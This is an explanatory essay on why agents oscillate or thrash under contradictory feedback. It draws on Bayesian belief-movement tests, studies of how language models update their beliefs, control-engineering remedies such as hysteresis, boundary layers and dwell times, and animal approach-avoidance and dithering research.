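# Oscillation and Thrashing in Agents That Receive Contradictory Feedback

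## What is oscillation, and when is changing one's mind a fault?

Here, an agent is anything that chooses an action, gets some information about the result, and chooses again, such as a thermostat, a program that learns a game by trial and error, a chatbot or a person. Feedback is any information the agent receives about its past choices or about what to do next, such as a temperature reading, a reward, a failed software test or a user's complaint. Feedback is contradictory when its signals, each taken alone, point to incompatible actions or answers. An agent that acts on each signal as it arrives may oscillate, meaning it keeps switching between the same few actions, answers or plans.

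Thrashing is oscillation that uses up effort without progress on the task. Suppose a user gives a 300-word product description to a writing assistant built on a language model and asks for something shorter. The assistant cuts the text to 150 words. The user then asks for more detail, so the assistant goes back up to 300. The user keeps alternating between the two requests. After eight messages, the assistant has made eight competent edits and the text is as long as it was at the start.

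No single edit was a mistake, and the assistant may even have followed its rules exactly. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, a later instruction overrides an earlier one with the same authority, according to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. An assistant that follows this rule will keep reversing its edits if the user keeps reversing the instructions.

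Oscillation has two common kinds of remedy. Damping weakens or slows the agent's response to new feedback, for instance by making only half of the requested cut. Commitment means keeping to a plan or an answer until a stated condition for reconsidering is met. Either would make the assistant oscillate less, but would also make it slower to follow a user who had a good reason to change the brief. An agent that fails to change when the available evidence warrants it is stubborn, though for a while it behaves the same as a sensibly committed one.

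Some other failures look like oscillation in a log but need different treatment. A coding agent that runs the same broken command ten times is repeating itself, and advice to stick with its choice would make things worse. Another such failure is drift, a slow movement in one direction with no return. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had the model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities for the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model had received no new evidence, so the shift was a fault of a sort, but the model was not going back and forth.

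Oscillation also doesn't prove that anyone gave the agent contradictory feedback. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording fell into a two-step cycle, with each version resembling the one two rounds back. On a scale where 1 means an exact repeat, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B 0.60. Any two paraphrases of a sentence share many words, so these scores are weak evidence of a cycle by themselves. The stronger evidence is that the even-numbered versions formed one cluster and the odd-numbered versions another. Switching between prompts, or between models, did not break the cycle.

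### Where the contradiction comes from

Whether the assistant should average the messages, obey the newest one or stop and ask depends on why they disagree.

The simplest case is noisy feedback about a question whose right answer never changes. Suppose each report is correct 75% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that always believes the latest report will be right 75% of the time, however many reports it gets, and will reverse itself on about three reports in eight. An agent that goes with the majority will be right about 97% of the time after eleven reports. Averaging the reports therefore reduces the error from noise, and damping is a crude form of averaging.

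The writing assistant can also oscillate when the feedback contains no noise. The user may have wanted about 220 words all along, in which case "shorter" was true of the 300-word version and "longer" was true of the 150-word version. Together, the two messages place the target between 150 and 300 words, but an assistant that considers only the latest message will overshoot the target in one direction and then the other.

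The second possibility is that the right answer has changed. For example, the user's website had room for 300 words in the morning and has room for only 150 now. The old messages describe a situation that no longer exists, so the agent should switch. Averaging them with the new ones would be a mistake, because it can delay the switch for a long time. Suppose an agent is counting reports that are each right 75% of the time, and the right answer changes after forty of them. The old answer is then about twenty votes ahead, and each new report narrows that lead by half a vote on average, so the agent will need about forty more reports before it changes its mind.

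Finally, the contradiction may come from objectives, or instructing parties, that no single action can satisfy. For example, a marketing manager wants a short text, a lawyer wants all the disclaimers included, and they take turns giving instructions. Gathering more reports won't help, because both people are reporting accurately, and switching between versions only changes which of them complains. The agent can instead trade the objectives off (with a text of medium length, or a short one that links to the disclaimers), rank them, or ask the two people to resolve the conflict.

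AI developers have mostly worked on ranking instructions by authority. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority and lets higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* gives the order as system message, then developer, then user, then the output of tools. This ranking settles a conflict between a developer and a user, but not one between the manager and the lawyer, because both are typing as the user. Their tie is broken in favour of the later message, which produces the thrashing.

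The agent sees much the same A, B, A, B pattern in all of these cases, but the arrangement gives some clues to the cause. Noise mixes the two signals at random, while a moved target puts nearly all the A's before nearly all the B's. When parties conflict, the signals divide by sender, and if the parties take turns, the signals alternate regularly. Ten coin flips have only a 2 in 1,024 chance of alternating perfectly, so an agent that has received ten perfectly alternating messages should doubt that the cause is noise. These clues are not very reliable with only three or four messages, and asking the user is easier than analyzing the pattern.

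### How much should a belief move?

All of this assumes that somebody can tell what the feedback meant, but often an observer sees only that an agent's opinion keeps changing. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to judge such an agent without knowing what evidence it received. The method starts from the fact that a Bayesian, an agent that revises its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, must on average become more certain as it changes its mind.

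For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability the agent gives to "yes". The agent's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when the agent is sure either way. Its movement is the sum of its squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the source of the evidence.

The proof, which Augenblick and Rabin (2019) gave in an earlier version of the same paper, takes a few lines. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. So the expected value of its next belief is its current belief, a condition that mathematicians call the martingale property. Now let the belief go from p to q in one step. Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement, and the algebra collapses:

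(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When the agent holds p, the factor (2p − 1) is a known number and the expected value of (p − q) is zero. The expression therefore averages to zero at every step, and so does the sum over any number of steps.

Their example with two coins illustrates the law. Somebody tosses two fair coins, one after the other, and the belief is the probability that both land heads. It starts at 0.25, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the belief rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

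Now consider an agent whose belief runs 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2.

| Belief p | Change | Squared change | Movement so far | Uncertainty p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | | | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 0.16 |

Movement totals 1.17. The agent started with only 0.25 of uncertainty and lost 0.09 of that, all in the first step. The three big swings didn't reduce it further. Any belief that returns to its starting value is as uncertain as it was at the start, even though its total movement has increased.

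This alone doesn't show that the agent is at fault, because the law is about averages, and a Bayesian can have an unlucky run of evidence that points one way and then the other. Since movement is never negative and should average no more than 0.25 here, a Bayesian's movement can reach 1.17 at most 21% of the time, so the agent's result is only suspicious. For questions that eventually get an answer, with a starting belief of 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their numerical work suggests that the real cutoff is nearer 1.31. One more swing would take the agent to 1.53, past 1.31. These are also worst-case figures, covering even the strangest sources of evidence. With a long run of ordinary reports of 75% accuracy, the 5% cutoff is only about 0.65.

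Stubbornness is harder to detect than thrashing. Suppose a politician is sure to win unless he makes a gaffe, and has a small chance of making one each day. A Bayesian who sees no gaffes becomes more certain of his victory in tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing. A single path with very little movement is therefore no evidence that an agent moves too little, and an observer needs many paths to show it.

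The law can also be used to detect an error that a calibration check would miss. Suppose an agent, like the writing assistant, believes only the latest report. If reports are 75% accurate, its belief keeps jumping between 0.75 and 0.25. The agent is well calibrated, because it is right 75% of the time when it is 75% confident. But its expected movement reaches the full 0.25 by the third report and keeps climbing, while its uncertainty never falls below 0.19.

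People fail the test too, though mostly by less than that. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who gave running probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 20%. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger excess in a national survey of what people expected to earn, where movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. The strength of the evidence also seems to matter. In experiments and in betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people underreact to strong signals and overreact to weak ones, which are the kind an agent with noisy feedback keeps receiving.

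The test has three limits. At p = 0.5 the factor (2p − 1) is zero, so no step that starts there can count against the agent, however unreasonable it is. Errors in measuring the beliefs add apparent movement. And the law in this form needs a quantity with a fixed scale, such as a probability. An estimate of how much money an action will earn can move up and down by any amount without showing that the agent broke a rule of probability, unless the observer also knows how uncertain the agent was about the sum.

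### Steady beliefs and flipping actions

A reversal of action is much weaker evidence of a fault than a reversal of belief. Suppose an agent's belief alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent always acts on the likelier answer. Its action reverses every time its belief changes, but each change adds only 0.0004 to movement. A hundred reversals add 0.04, well below the 0.25 of uncertainty that the agent started with.

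Even a perfect Bayesian can change its mind repeatedly. Augenblick and Rabin imagine two politicians who take turns to speak, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per speech of a gaffe that loses the election. Whoever speaks next is very slightly behind, so an observer who updates correctly changes favourites after every speech without a gaffe. There is a more than 90% chance that this happens a hundred times in a row. The observer's probability that a given politician will win moves only between about 0.49975 and 0.50025. If the observer has to put up a new campaign poster at each change, these changes become expensive even though every update is rational.

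The fault here is in the rule that turns beliefs into actions, not in the beliefs themselves. The rule ignores the switching cost, which is what the agent loses by the change itself, however good the new action is. When two options are nearly equal in value, the agent gains almost nothing by moving to the better one, so even a small switching cost outweighs the gain. The agent could keep updating its beliefs as before but change its action only when the new one is better by a clear margin. Engineers do this with hysteresis, which uses one threshold for switching over and a different one for switching back.

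A belief can also swing widely, say between 0.55 and 0.95, without changing the agent's action. Researchers usually measure how a language model responds to "Are you sure?" by counting reversed answers. That count can miss unstable beliefs and can also misclassify sensible ones as faulty.

### Do language models pass?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the reasoning that language models write before they answer satisfies the martingale property. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted a straight line predicting each change in belief from the belief just before it. The slope is zero for a Bayesian. A positive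 slope means that a model leaning towards "yes" tends to lean further, which they call entrenchment.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. With a slope of 0.1, the next step moves a model at 0.8 on average 0.05 further towards "yes" than a model at 0.3, and a chain of reasoning has many steps. Telling the models to think critically barely helped. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, though none was reliably different from zero. On forecasting questions, set-ups with slopes further from zero made worse predictions.

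That is closer to stubbornness than to oscillation, but a model that held a firm view from the start and merely spelled it out more plainly as it wrote would also get a positive slope. More importantly, He and colleagues studied models that talked to themselves, with no new evidence from outside, so the result may not apply to an agent that receives contradictory feedback.

The study closest to that position found the opposite fault. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan chemistry and biology experiments in batches. After each batch, the models received real results from published data. The researchers tracked the probability each model gave to a given ingredient being in the best recipe, and ran both the slope test and Augenblick and Rabin's movement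 test. Averaged over models and datasets, beliefs moved too much at every step and the slopes were negative, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. The first batch of results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones.

Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in how others had used the tests. If the judge that reads the beliefs makes random errors, even a perfect Bayesian seems to overreact. In their simulation, such an agent scored a slope of −0.035, and their correction brought it back to about zero. The real models still showed overreaction after the correction. The flaw cannot explain the entrenchment found in 2025, because random errors push the slope down and those slopes were positive. The correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one step to the next, which would not hold if the judge misread a model the same way every time.

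Together, the two studies suggest that language models stick to their beliefs when they reason alone and overreact when data arrive. This is a guess that fits the results, since the models and tasks also differed and nobody has isolated the cause. Although the models in the later study changed their beliefs too much, they didn't jump between distant options and mostly proposed experiments close to the ones they already had.

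Larger, more capable models may update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this pattern in models from five families that had only been pre-trained. But in the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), updating got worse as play went on. The models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs they stated, at least in the early rounds.

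## Why do feedback controllers chatter, and what stops it?

The writing assistant oscillated even though the feedback was accurate, because it reacted so strongly to each message. Simple machines also oscillate when their information arrives late, and engineers can calculate the size and speed of those swings.

Take a machine that should sit at a target position. Its controller has only two settings, up and down, and either one moves the machine at speed K. The controller always pushes towards the target, but its sensor reports the position with a delay of T. If x is the machine's distance above the target, the rule is

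rate of change of x = −K × sign of x(t − T)

Suppose the machine is rising and crosses the target at time 0. The latest reading still shows it below the target, so the controller keeps pushing up. The reading of the crossing arrives at time T, when the machine is KT too high, and the controller reverses. The machine passes the target on its way down at 2T. The reading of that crossing arrives at 3T, when the machine is KT too low, and the controller reverses again. At 4T the machine is back at the target, rising, and the cycle repeats. With a speed K of 2 cm per second and a delay T of half a second, the machine swings 1 cm each way and completes a cycle every 2 seconds.

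Only reducing the speed or the delay would shrink the swings. A more precise sensor would not help, because the readings were already accurate and each push was right for the reading that prompted it.

The oscillation also never dies out by itself. Fridman, Fridman and Shustin prove in *Steady Modes in Relay Systems with Delay* that any motion of this machine, apart from sitting exactly on the target, ends in a repeating cycle. Faster cycles are possible in theory, with swings a fifth or a ninth as large. In the first of these, each reading is one and a quarter cycles old instead of a quarter of a cycle. Both readings come from the same point in the cycle, so the controller responds the same way. But the faster cycles are unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to end them, and only the slow cycle lasts.

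When the delay is very short, the cycle becomes small and fast, which engineers call chattering. *Sliding Mode Control*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, lists delays, sensor noise and the limited speed of motors and valves as causes. Chattering wastes energy and wears out parts.

Engineers accept such an abrupt controller because it needs little information. As long as K is larger than any outside push, the machine will turn back towards the target, whatever the push's exact size. Sliding mode control builds on this. The designer picks a relation that the machine should obey, such as a cart's speed towards a mark being proportional to its remaining distance. The controller accelerates at full strength when the cart is too slow for the relation and brakes at full strength when it is too fast. Without delay, the cart would slide along the relation to the mark, and weaker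 outside forces could not move it off. Delay makes it zigzag around the relation instead.

Some sensors also report only which side of the target the machine is on, which limits how the controller can respond. A user who types only "shorter" or "longer" gives a writing assistant the same kind of information.

The method has a limit when errors grow on their own, as they do for a pole balanced on end. In a simple model of such a system, Fridman and colleagues show that the controller can keep the swings bounded if the delay is shorter than the time an uncontrolled error takes to double and the starting error is small enough.

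### Hysteresis, and a thermostat

With hysteresis of half-width h, the controller starts pushing down only when the reading rises above h, and starts pushing up only when it falls below −h. The machine now travels to h before the reading that matters is even taken, and then overshoots by KT as before. So

swing each way = h + KT

time for a full cycle = 4(h/K + T)

Switching becomes less frequent, but the error grows in proportion to the length of the cycle, because the swing is always K times a quarter of the cycle. Halving the number of switches therefore doubles the size of the swings.

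A thermostat is set to 20°C. The room warms by 0.1°C a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off, and the sensor lags five minutes behind the room.

| Half-width of the band | Room temperature | Full cycle | Switches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hysteresis | 19.5 to 20.5°C | 20 minutes | 6 |
| 0.2°C | 19.3 to 20.7°C | 28 minutes | about 4 |
| 1°C | 18.5 to 21.5°C | 60 minutes | 2 |

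On these figures, the narrow band adds little, but it becomes useful if the sensor also makes random errors. Suppose the errors are up to 0.1°C and the thermostat takes a reading every second. Between 19.9 and 20.1°C, an error can put the reading on the wrong side of 20. The room needs about two minutes to cross that zone, so a thermostat without hysteresis takes some 120 readings there, any of which may flip the heater. The narrow band prevents this completely. Once the heater has switched off at a reading of 20.2°C, it won't come on again until a reading falls to 19.8°C, and errors of 0.1°C are too small to cause that drop.

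The narrow band therefore removes the useless switching but loosens temperature control by 0.2°C. Widening it to 1°C loosens control by another 0.8°C and only halves a switching rate that was already low, so the wide band makes sense only if each switch is expensive.

Hysteresis does not correct for an outside disturbance. On a cold night, the room might warm by only 0.05°C a minute and cool by 0.15°C. With the narrow band, the temperature then swings between 19.05 and 20.45°C and averages 19.75°C, because it drops more than it rises during each five-minute lag.

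### Gentler responses

A boundary layer is a zone extending a distance w on either side of the target, in which the controller responds in proportion to the error. Outside the zone, the controller still pushes at full strength. For the thermostat, this means replacing the on-off switch with a valve that is half open at 20°C and opens further as the room gets colder.

Inside the layer, the rule becomes

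rate of change of x = −(K/w) × x(t − T)

and the single number KT/w determines how the machine behaves. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the limits. Up to 1/e, or about 0.37, a machine that starts at rest away from the target approaches it without ever crossing it. Between 0.37 and π/2, which is about 1.57, it overshoots, but the swings die out. Above 1.57, the swings grow until the machine leaves the layer and the limit on the controller's strength stops them growing. They can never exceed KT, the distance the machine covers at full speed during the delay.

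The lecture notes *Delay equations in biology* derive the π/2 by finding when a steady wave can sustain itself. The rate of change of a sine wave runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the wave. The controller produces a rate of change by reversing the sign of an old reading, which shifts the wave by half a cycle. The timing therefore fits if the reading is a quarter of a cycle old, which makes the cycle 4T long. A wave of height A and length 4T has a maximum rate of change of πA/(2T). The controller supplies a maximum of KA/w, and the two are equal when KT/w is π/2. If the response is weaker, the wave fades.

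In the thermostat example, KT is 0.5°C, so the swings die out if w is more than 0.32°C and the room never overshoots if w is at least 1.36°C.

A wider layer also holds the room less closely to its target. On the cold night, the valve has to stay more than half open, which it does only while the room is below 20°C. With w at 1.4°C, the room settles at a steady 19.3°C. A layer of 0.4°C would hold it at 19.8°C, but KT/w would be 1.25, and the room would swing for a long time before settling.

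Real machines also contain small lags that their designers left out of the model. *Analysis of Chattering in Sliding Mode Control Systems* (Boiko, 2011) shows that, with such lags, a boundary layer prevents chattering only if the slope of the response inside it, K/w, is low enough. In a worked example with a slightly slow actuator, the limit was about 100, and the system chattered at a slope just above it. A slope almost five times as steep changed the frequency by less than 1%, which suggests that the frequency came mainly from the neglected lag. *A New Design for Chattering Reduction in Sliding Mode Control* (Chen and Chen) notes that boundary layers also become ineffective when measurement noise is high. If the noise is larger than w, the reading jumps from one side of the layer to the other, and the controller goes back to pushing at full strength.

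If a response is stable with a fixed delay, it is also stable when the delays vary around the same average, as Bernard and Crauste (2014) prove in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*. An engineer who knows only the average delay can therefore still use the π/2 limit. The fixed-delay limit for overshooting doesn't carry over in the same way. With exponentially distributed delays, where most are short and a few are long, Haskovec reports that overshooting begins when KT/w reaches 0.25, where T is now the average delay.

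A deadband makes the controller do nothing while the reading is within a distance b of the target. Suppose the machine stays put when nothing pushes it. It enters the band at full speed K and travels a further KT before the controller stops pushing, after a delay T. If the band's full width, 2b, is more than KT, the machine stops inside it and the oscillation ends. If the band is narrower, the machine leaves the other side and keeps swinging KT − b to each side of the target. The controller never corrects an error smaller than b, and a steady outside push will repeatedly carry the machine to the edge of the band, so some switching remains.

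Reducing K also shrinks the swings. Fridman and colleagues describe a controller that predicts its next crossing from the timing of earlier ones and reduces K at that moment. If the predictions are accurate enough, each reduction shrinks the swings by a constant factor, so they fade towards zero. The writing assistant could do something similar by halving the size of its edits whenever the user reverses direction. It would cut the text from 300 words to 150, then add 75 to reach 225, within five words of the 220 the user wanted.

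The method works badly when the target moves. After three reversals, the assistant's edits would be under 20 words, and a user who now needed 400 words would have to ask many times. A weakened controller has the same trouble with outside pushes, and the proof by Fridman and colleagues assumes there are none when the machine is at the target.

### Switching between controllers that each work

Many systems, such as an autopilot with different settings for climbing and cruising, switch between whole controllers. Switching can drive the system away from its target even if each controller would bring it there on its own.

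A toy example has two errors, x and y, that should both be zero. At each step, controller A sets x to twice y and then y to zero. Controller B sets y to twice x and then x to zero. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, controller A alone produces (2, 0) and then (0, 0). Controller B alone also finishes in two steps. But if they alternate, the errors go (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16) and keep doubling. Each controller's first step turns one error into a larger one of the other kind, and the other controller takes over before a second step can remove it.

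The remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time for which each controller stays in charge. In the toy example, two steps are enough. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that an average is enough too. They limit the number of switches N in any stretch of time of length t by

N ≤ N₀ + t/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows an occasional burst of quick switches. For any suitably bounded family of stable linear systems, some τ is long enough to make the switched system stable for every N₀.

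The reasoning resembles bookkeeping. Give each controller a measure of how far the system is from its target, and call it energy. While a controller is in charge, its energy falls at a rate of at least r, so that it shrinks like e^(−rt). The next controller measures the same situation differently, so each switch can multiply the energy by some factor, but by no more than μ. After N switches in time t, the energy is at most μ^N × e^(−rt) times what it was. Put in the bound on N, and this shrinks to zero if

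τ > (ln μ)/r

For example, if a switch can quadruple the energy and the energy halves every second, the switches must be more than two seconds apart on average. Three quick switches could multiply the energy by 64, but the system would still recover.

A serious drawback of a fixed dwell time is that it prevents switching away from even a bad controller until the time is up. Hespanha and Morse point out that in a nonlinear system, where effects need not be proportional to their causes, the state can go to infinity before then.

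### Choosing a controller by its record

In adaptive control, the designer does not know exactly how the machine behaves, so they prepare several candidate models, each with its own controller. A program called a supervisor chooses which controller to use, and scores each model by adding up its squared prediction errors. If the supervisor always chooses the controller whose model has the lowest score, it can switch endlessly between controllers when two models are nearly tied.

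Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992), in *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*, studied a version with hysteresis, which Middleton and colleagues had introduced in 1988. The supervisor keeps the current controller until another model's score is lower by more than a margin h, then switches to the controller whose model has the lowest score. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, gives the central result that if at least one model's score stays bounded, the switching stops after a finite time and the final controller's score is also bounded.

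The supervisor can switch only a limited number of times if the list of models is finite and the best model's score stays bounded. It adopts a controller when that controller's model has the lowest score, and drops it when the score is more than h above the lowest. Scores never fall, so a model's score rises by at least h each time its controller is adopted and then dropped. Suppose the best model's score never exceeds 10 and h is 2. A model with a score above 10 can't be the lowest, so each controller can be adopted at most six times. With four models, that allows at most 24 adoptions in total.

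The argument fails when there is noise, because even the true model then makes prediction errors. Its score grows without limit, so no bound like the 10 exists. Morse lists this among the method's weaknesses, along with real behaviour that none of the models captures and the time the supervisor needs for its calculations.

The usual repair is to let old errors fade from the scores. This also helps if the machine itself changes, since the supervisor doesn't have to wait for new evidence to outweigh a long history, as the agent with a lead of twenty votes had to. But scores can now fall as well as rise, and the switching may never stop. Hespanha and Morse showed that it can still be slow on average. In their version, a rival's score has to be lower by a factor of 1 + h. If the scores fade at a rate of 2λ and there are m models, the average dwell time is at least

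ln(1 + h)/(2λm)

When h is 1, a rival model must score at most half the current model's score to replace it, and the guaranteed average time between switches is the half-life of the supervisor's memory divided by the number of models. With a half-life of 40 seconds and four models, switches are at least ten seconds apart on average. A larger margin or a longer memory lengthens this time, but also makes the supervisor slower to respond when the machine really has changed. Hespanha and Morse prove that the system stays bounded under any bounded noise if the margin and memory are in the right proportion, though their proof assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right.

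### What the designer has to know

These remedies require different amounts of knowledge. For hysteresis on a single switch, the designer needs only a rough idea of how noisy the sensor is. For a boundary layer or a deadband, the designer needs to know the speed K and the delay, because these remedies are meant to end the oscillation and can do so only if they are wide enough. If a thermostat's real delay is ten minutes but its designer believed it was five, the band may be too narrow to end the oscillation.

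| Remedy | With a delay of 5 minutes | With a delay of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis, h = 0.2°C | Swings of 0.7°C each way | Swings of 1.2°C each way |
| Boundary layer, w = 0.5°C | Swings die out | Swings never die out |
| Deadband, b = 0.3°C | Room settles within 0.3°C | Swings of 0.7°C each way |

(The deadband row assumes a heater with a middle setting that holds the temperature steady.)

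As the delay grows, hysteresis gets worse gradually, while the deadband and the boundary layer stop doing their job. Even so, the temperature swings less with the failed deadband than with hysteresis, so hysteresis isn't the most accurate choice. A designer who is unsure of the delay can widen the boundary layer. With a 1.4°C layer, the temperature would still settle under the longer delay, but the room would be 0.7°C too cold on the cold night.

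Dwell times between controllers need the most detailed model. The designer has to know how quickly each controller reduces the error and how much damage a switch can do. To use the stability guarantee in Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, the designer also has to know how long delays can get, because the guarantee requires upper limits on the delays as well as a lower limit on the average dwell time.

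Choosing a controller by its record requires a list of models that includes a good one, but Morse also describes a supervisor that needs no models. It tries the controllers in a fixed, repeating order and measures each one's squared error over an initial dwell time. It keeps the controller until the total error exceeds a certain multiple of that first measurement, and the multiple goes up by one after every switch. A working controller's total error is limited, so the multiple eventually becomes high enough for the supervisor to keep that controller permanently. However, the supervisor may first go through every bad controller several times, and Morse doesn't expect it to perform well with a long list of controllers. This method also fails under steady noise, because even a good controller's total error then grows until it exceeds any multiple.

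Nobody has measured anything like K, μ or the error decay rate for a chatbot or a coding agent. A switching margin is therefore easier to borrow from control engineering than a dwell time backed by a proof, but its size still has to be set by trial or by how much work each switch wastes.

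## Why do agents waver when two objectives conflict?

Unlike a thermostat, which has one target, the writing assistant that serves both a marketing manager and a lawyer has two. No text fully satisfies both people, even if their wishes never change and the assistant understands them perfectly. Psychologists studied this kind of conflict in rats long before such assistants existed.

The psychologist Neal Miller trained hungry rats to run down a short alley to food, then gave them an electric shock when they reached it. On later runs, according to the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, the rats went part of the way and stopped, stopping farther from the food if the shock had been stronger. Miller explained this in 1944 with a theory of approach-avoidance conflict, in which a goal that an animal both wants and fears creates tendencies to approach and to avoid it. Both tendencies grow stronger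 as the animal gets nearer, but avoidance grows faster.

Suppose that at distance d from the food the approach tendency has strength 10 − d and the avoidance tendency has strength 14 − 3d.

| Distance from food | Approach | Avoidance | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 towards the food |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 towards |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 2 away |
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 4 away |

The rat ends up at distance 2 whichever side it starts from. A stronger shock that adds 2 to avoidance everywhere moves the stopping point back to 3, as Miller saw. Extra hunger that adds 2 to approach moves the stopping point forward to 1, where both tendencies have a strength of 11 instead of 8. A bigger reward therefore brings the rat closer to the food and leaves it more frightened when it stops.

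An agent between two attractive options tends to settle on one. Suppose a rat is in an alley 10 units long, with food at one end and water at the other, and each attracts it with a strength of 10 minus its distance from the rat. In the middle, both pull with strength 5. Any small disturbance can start the rat moving, and one unit towards the food changes the pulls to 6 and 4, so it keeps going. If the rat instead fears both ends, each step towards one strengthens the push back, so it stays in the middle.

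### From standstill to wavering

If the rat's speed is proportional to the net tendency, it slows down as it nears the balance point at distance 2 and stays there without wavering. To waver, it has to overshoot that point. Delay can cause this, as it did with the thermostat, and so can momentum, because a heavy body is still moving when it gets there.

Discrete actions can also cause oscillation. Suppose the agent can move only in steps of 1 and starts 2.5 from the food. The net tendency there is towards the food, so it steps to 1.5. At 1.5 the net tendency is away from the food, so it steps back to 2.5 and repeats the cycle forever. An assistant that can include only every disclaimer or none has the same problem.

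In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch selenium from a pool whose surroundings could destroy it. The order was given casually, so the robot's drive to obey it is weak, while its drive to protect itself grows stronger as it nears the pool. The two drives balance at a certain distance, so the robot keeps circling the pool at that distance.

### Why animals don't dither

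A hungry and thirsty animal would waver if it always served its greater need. Eating would soon make thirst the stronger need, and drinking would then make hunger the stronger one. Once the two were level, the animal would switch between food and water after every mouthful. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call this dithering.

Dithering between two needs is the best strategy if switching takes no time. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) calculates an animal's penalty by adding the squares of its two deficits at the moment something interrupts it. Deficits of 5 and 5 give a penalty of 50, while deficits of 0 and 10 give 100, so the animal does better by keeping the two level. But food and water are usually in different places, and an animal reduces neither deficit while walking between them.

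The biologists Houston and Sumida proposed a solution in 1985, in which an activity strengthens the tendency to continue it. As Marshall and colleagues restate the model, the tendency to eat is the food deficit plus a feedback term f, with

rate of change of f = β × (rate at which the deficit falls) − α × f

While the animal eats, the feedback builds up and then levels off, and it fades after the animal stops. In a simplified model, f is 3 during an activity and 0 otherwise. An animal with both deficits at 10 starts to eat and continues until its food deficit drops below 7. It then drinks until its water deficit drops below 4, and eats again until its food deficit drops below 1. The activity itself creates a margin of hysteresis, so the animal has consumed about fifteen units with only two switches.

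Marshall and colleagues added cross-inhibition, in which each tendency also suppresses the other. Leaving aside the deficits, suppose each tendency fades at a rate a and loses b times the strength of its rival. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

rate of change of the gap = (b − a) × gap

A small lead grows by itself if b is larger than a, so the balance becomes unstable, as it was in the middle of the alley with food and water. In the simulations, the animal did best when b was larger than a, for every combination of travel time and interruption rate tested. The benefit was modest. Settings with b larger than a came within 3% of the best result, while the best and worst settings differed by an average of over 12%.

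It is hard to tell which mechanism real animals use because Houston and Sumida's model and an older model based on inhibition produce very similar behaviour. Animals do respond to how hard it is to switch. Marshall and colleagues list experiments in several species where moving food sources further apart led to longer visits and fewer switches.

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea et al., 2023), mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose repeatedly between food and water from two equally close spouts. They made long runs of the same choice and then switched suddenly, rather than satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, alternating regularly, or choosing at random. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated the previous choice more than 90% of the time. Across all sessions, run lengths fitted a constant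 6% chance of switching at each choice, or about 16 choices per run.

The mice kept to one spout although reaching the other took almost no effort. Houston and Sumida's model accounts for this persistence but not for the random timing of their switches, because in the model the animal's needs determine exactly when it switches. Richman and colleagues instead describe the brain's goal as a state that noise occasionally pushes from one valley into another, with the animal's needs setting the depth of each valley.

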